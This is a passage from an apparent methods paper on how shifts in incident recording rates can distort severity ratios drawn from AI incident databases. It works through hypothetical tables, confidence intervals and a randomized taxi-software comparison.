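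This undermines any trend that a researcher reads directly from the database. Someone who counted AIID matches and divided by the threefold rise in exposure would conclude that chatbots had become twice as dangerous per conversation, when the better estimate is that the danger fell by almost half. This doesn't affect the "mitigating" result, which uses the database counts only as a minimum, because they are far too low to change it.

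### How large a change in recording would explain the result?

For most kinds of AI incident, none of these methods will give a value for q_m or q_S. A researcher can still work out how much these values would have to change to explain the result, and ask whether a change of that size is plausible.

If r rises from 12 to 20, a 1.67-fold rise in q_m/q_S explains all of it. With a true ratio fixed at 240, any of these changes would do:

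| What changes | q_m | q_S | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3% | 60% | 12 |
| More minor incidents recorded | 5% | 60% | 20 |
| Fewer severe incidents recorded | 3% | 36% | 20 |
| Some of each | 4% | 48% | 20 |

A rise in q_m from 3 to 5 per cent is small in absolute terms, and a single local newspaper could cause it by starting to print readers' complaints.

Documented changes in recording have often been larger than 1.67-fold. The FAA's new definition multiplied its ratio by about 2.5, Milwaukee's switch to testing sicker patients at least halved the number of milder flu cases per hospital case, and the US Geological Survey's decision to leave out small foreign earthquakes cut its ratio to about a quarter. No equivalent measurement exists for the AIID, but the implied 3.6-fold rise in its coverage of harmful chatbot conversations suggests that its recording can change too.

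Company filings also show that what companies make public can change severalfold within a few years for one kind of harm and hardly at all for another. *Whose Risks Count?* reports that the company involved had disclosed the relevant type of risk for 39 per cent of system failures in 2016–19 and 81 per cent in 2024–26. For incidents of discrimination or toxic content that affected whole groups, the share rose from 15 per cent before 2024 to 97 per cent afterwards, while for harms such as disinformation it never exceeded 5 per cent. These figures measure which risks were disclosed rather than which incidents were recorded, so they can't be used to correct r.

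A rise in r from 12 to 20 is therefore not evidence of a real change by itself, but it can be if the researcher can limit how much recording changed. Suppose a comparison with mandatory reports shows that q_m/q_S changed by a factor of between 0.8 and 1.5. Then R rose by a factor of between 1.1 and 2.1, so at least some of the rise in r is real. If the limits are 0.8 and 2.5, R could have fallen by as much as a third or roughly doubled.

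Random error adds further uncertainty. With 720 minor and 60 severe records in the first year and 1,200 and 60 in the second, the 95 per cent interval for the factor by which r rose is 1.15 to 2.4. The rise is statistically significant, but a 15 per cent increase in q_m/q_S would be enough to make the data compatible with no real change.

A large fall in r can be easier to interpret than a rise, because q_S has much less room to grow than q_m. If q_S starts at 60 per cent, it can rise to at most 100 per cent, which would divide r by 1.67. Suppose r falls from 12 to 5, a factor of 2.4. Changes in recording could explain the whole fall only if q_m also dropped by at least 30 per cent. Such a drop is hard to believe if complaints, press coverage and editors' working hours all held steady or grew, and a real shift towards severe incidents then becomes the better explanation.

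Growth in use also tends to make the worst case on record more severe, even if each failure is no more likely to be fatal than before. If one failure in 10,000 kills somebody, 1,000 failures have about a 10 per cent chance of including a death and 30,000 have a 95 per cent chance. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that the upper limit of severity is rising, from invented refund policies in 2022 to wrongful-death cases in 2025. It also reports that companies' spending on frontier AI grew by more than 300 per cent in 2025. The paper may be right about severity, since AI agents can now do more damage than a chatbot that only answers questions, but the sequence of cases would look much the same if the upper limit were not rising.

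The most convincing evidence would be a change in r that appears in one product but not in a similar one that the same reporters cover. Suppose a company updates the software in a randomly chosen half of its taxis in a city, and r rises from 12 to 20 for the updated cars. If r also rises from 12 to 18 for the cars without the update, recording or some other shared cause probably explains most of the increase, and the software could explain only the remaining factor of 1.1. If r stays at 12 for the cars without the update, a change in the city's press coverage can't explain the difference, unless reporters knew which cars had the update and treated them differently. This second result would be good evidence that the update changed the true ratio, provided there were enough severe incidents to rule out chance and the result held after recoding and correcting for delay.
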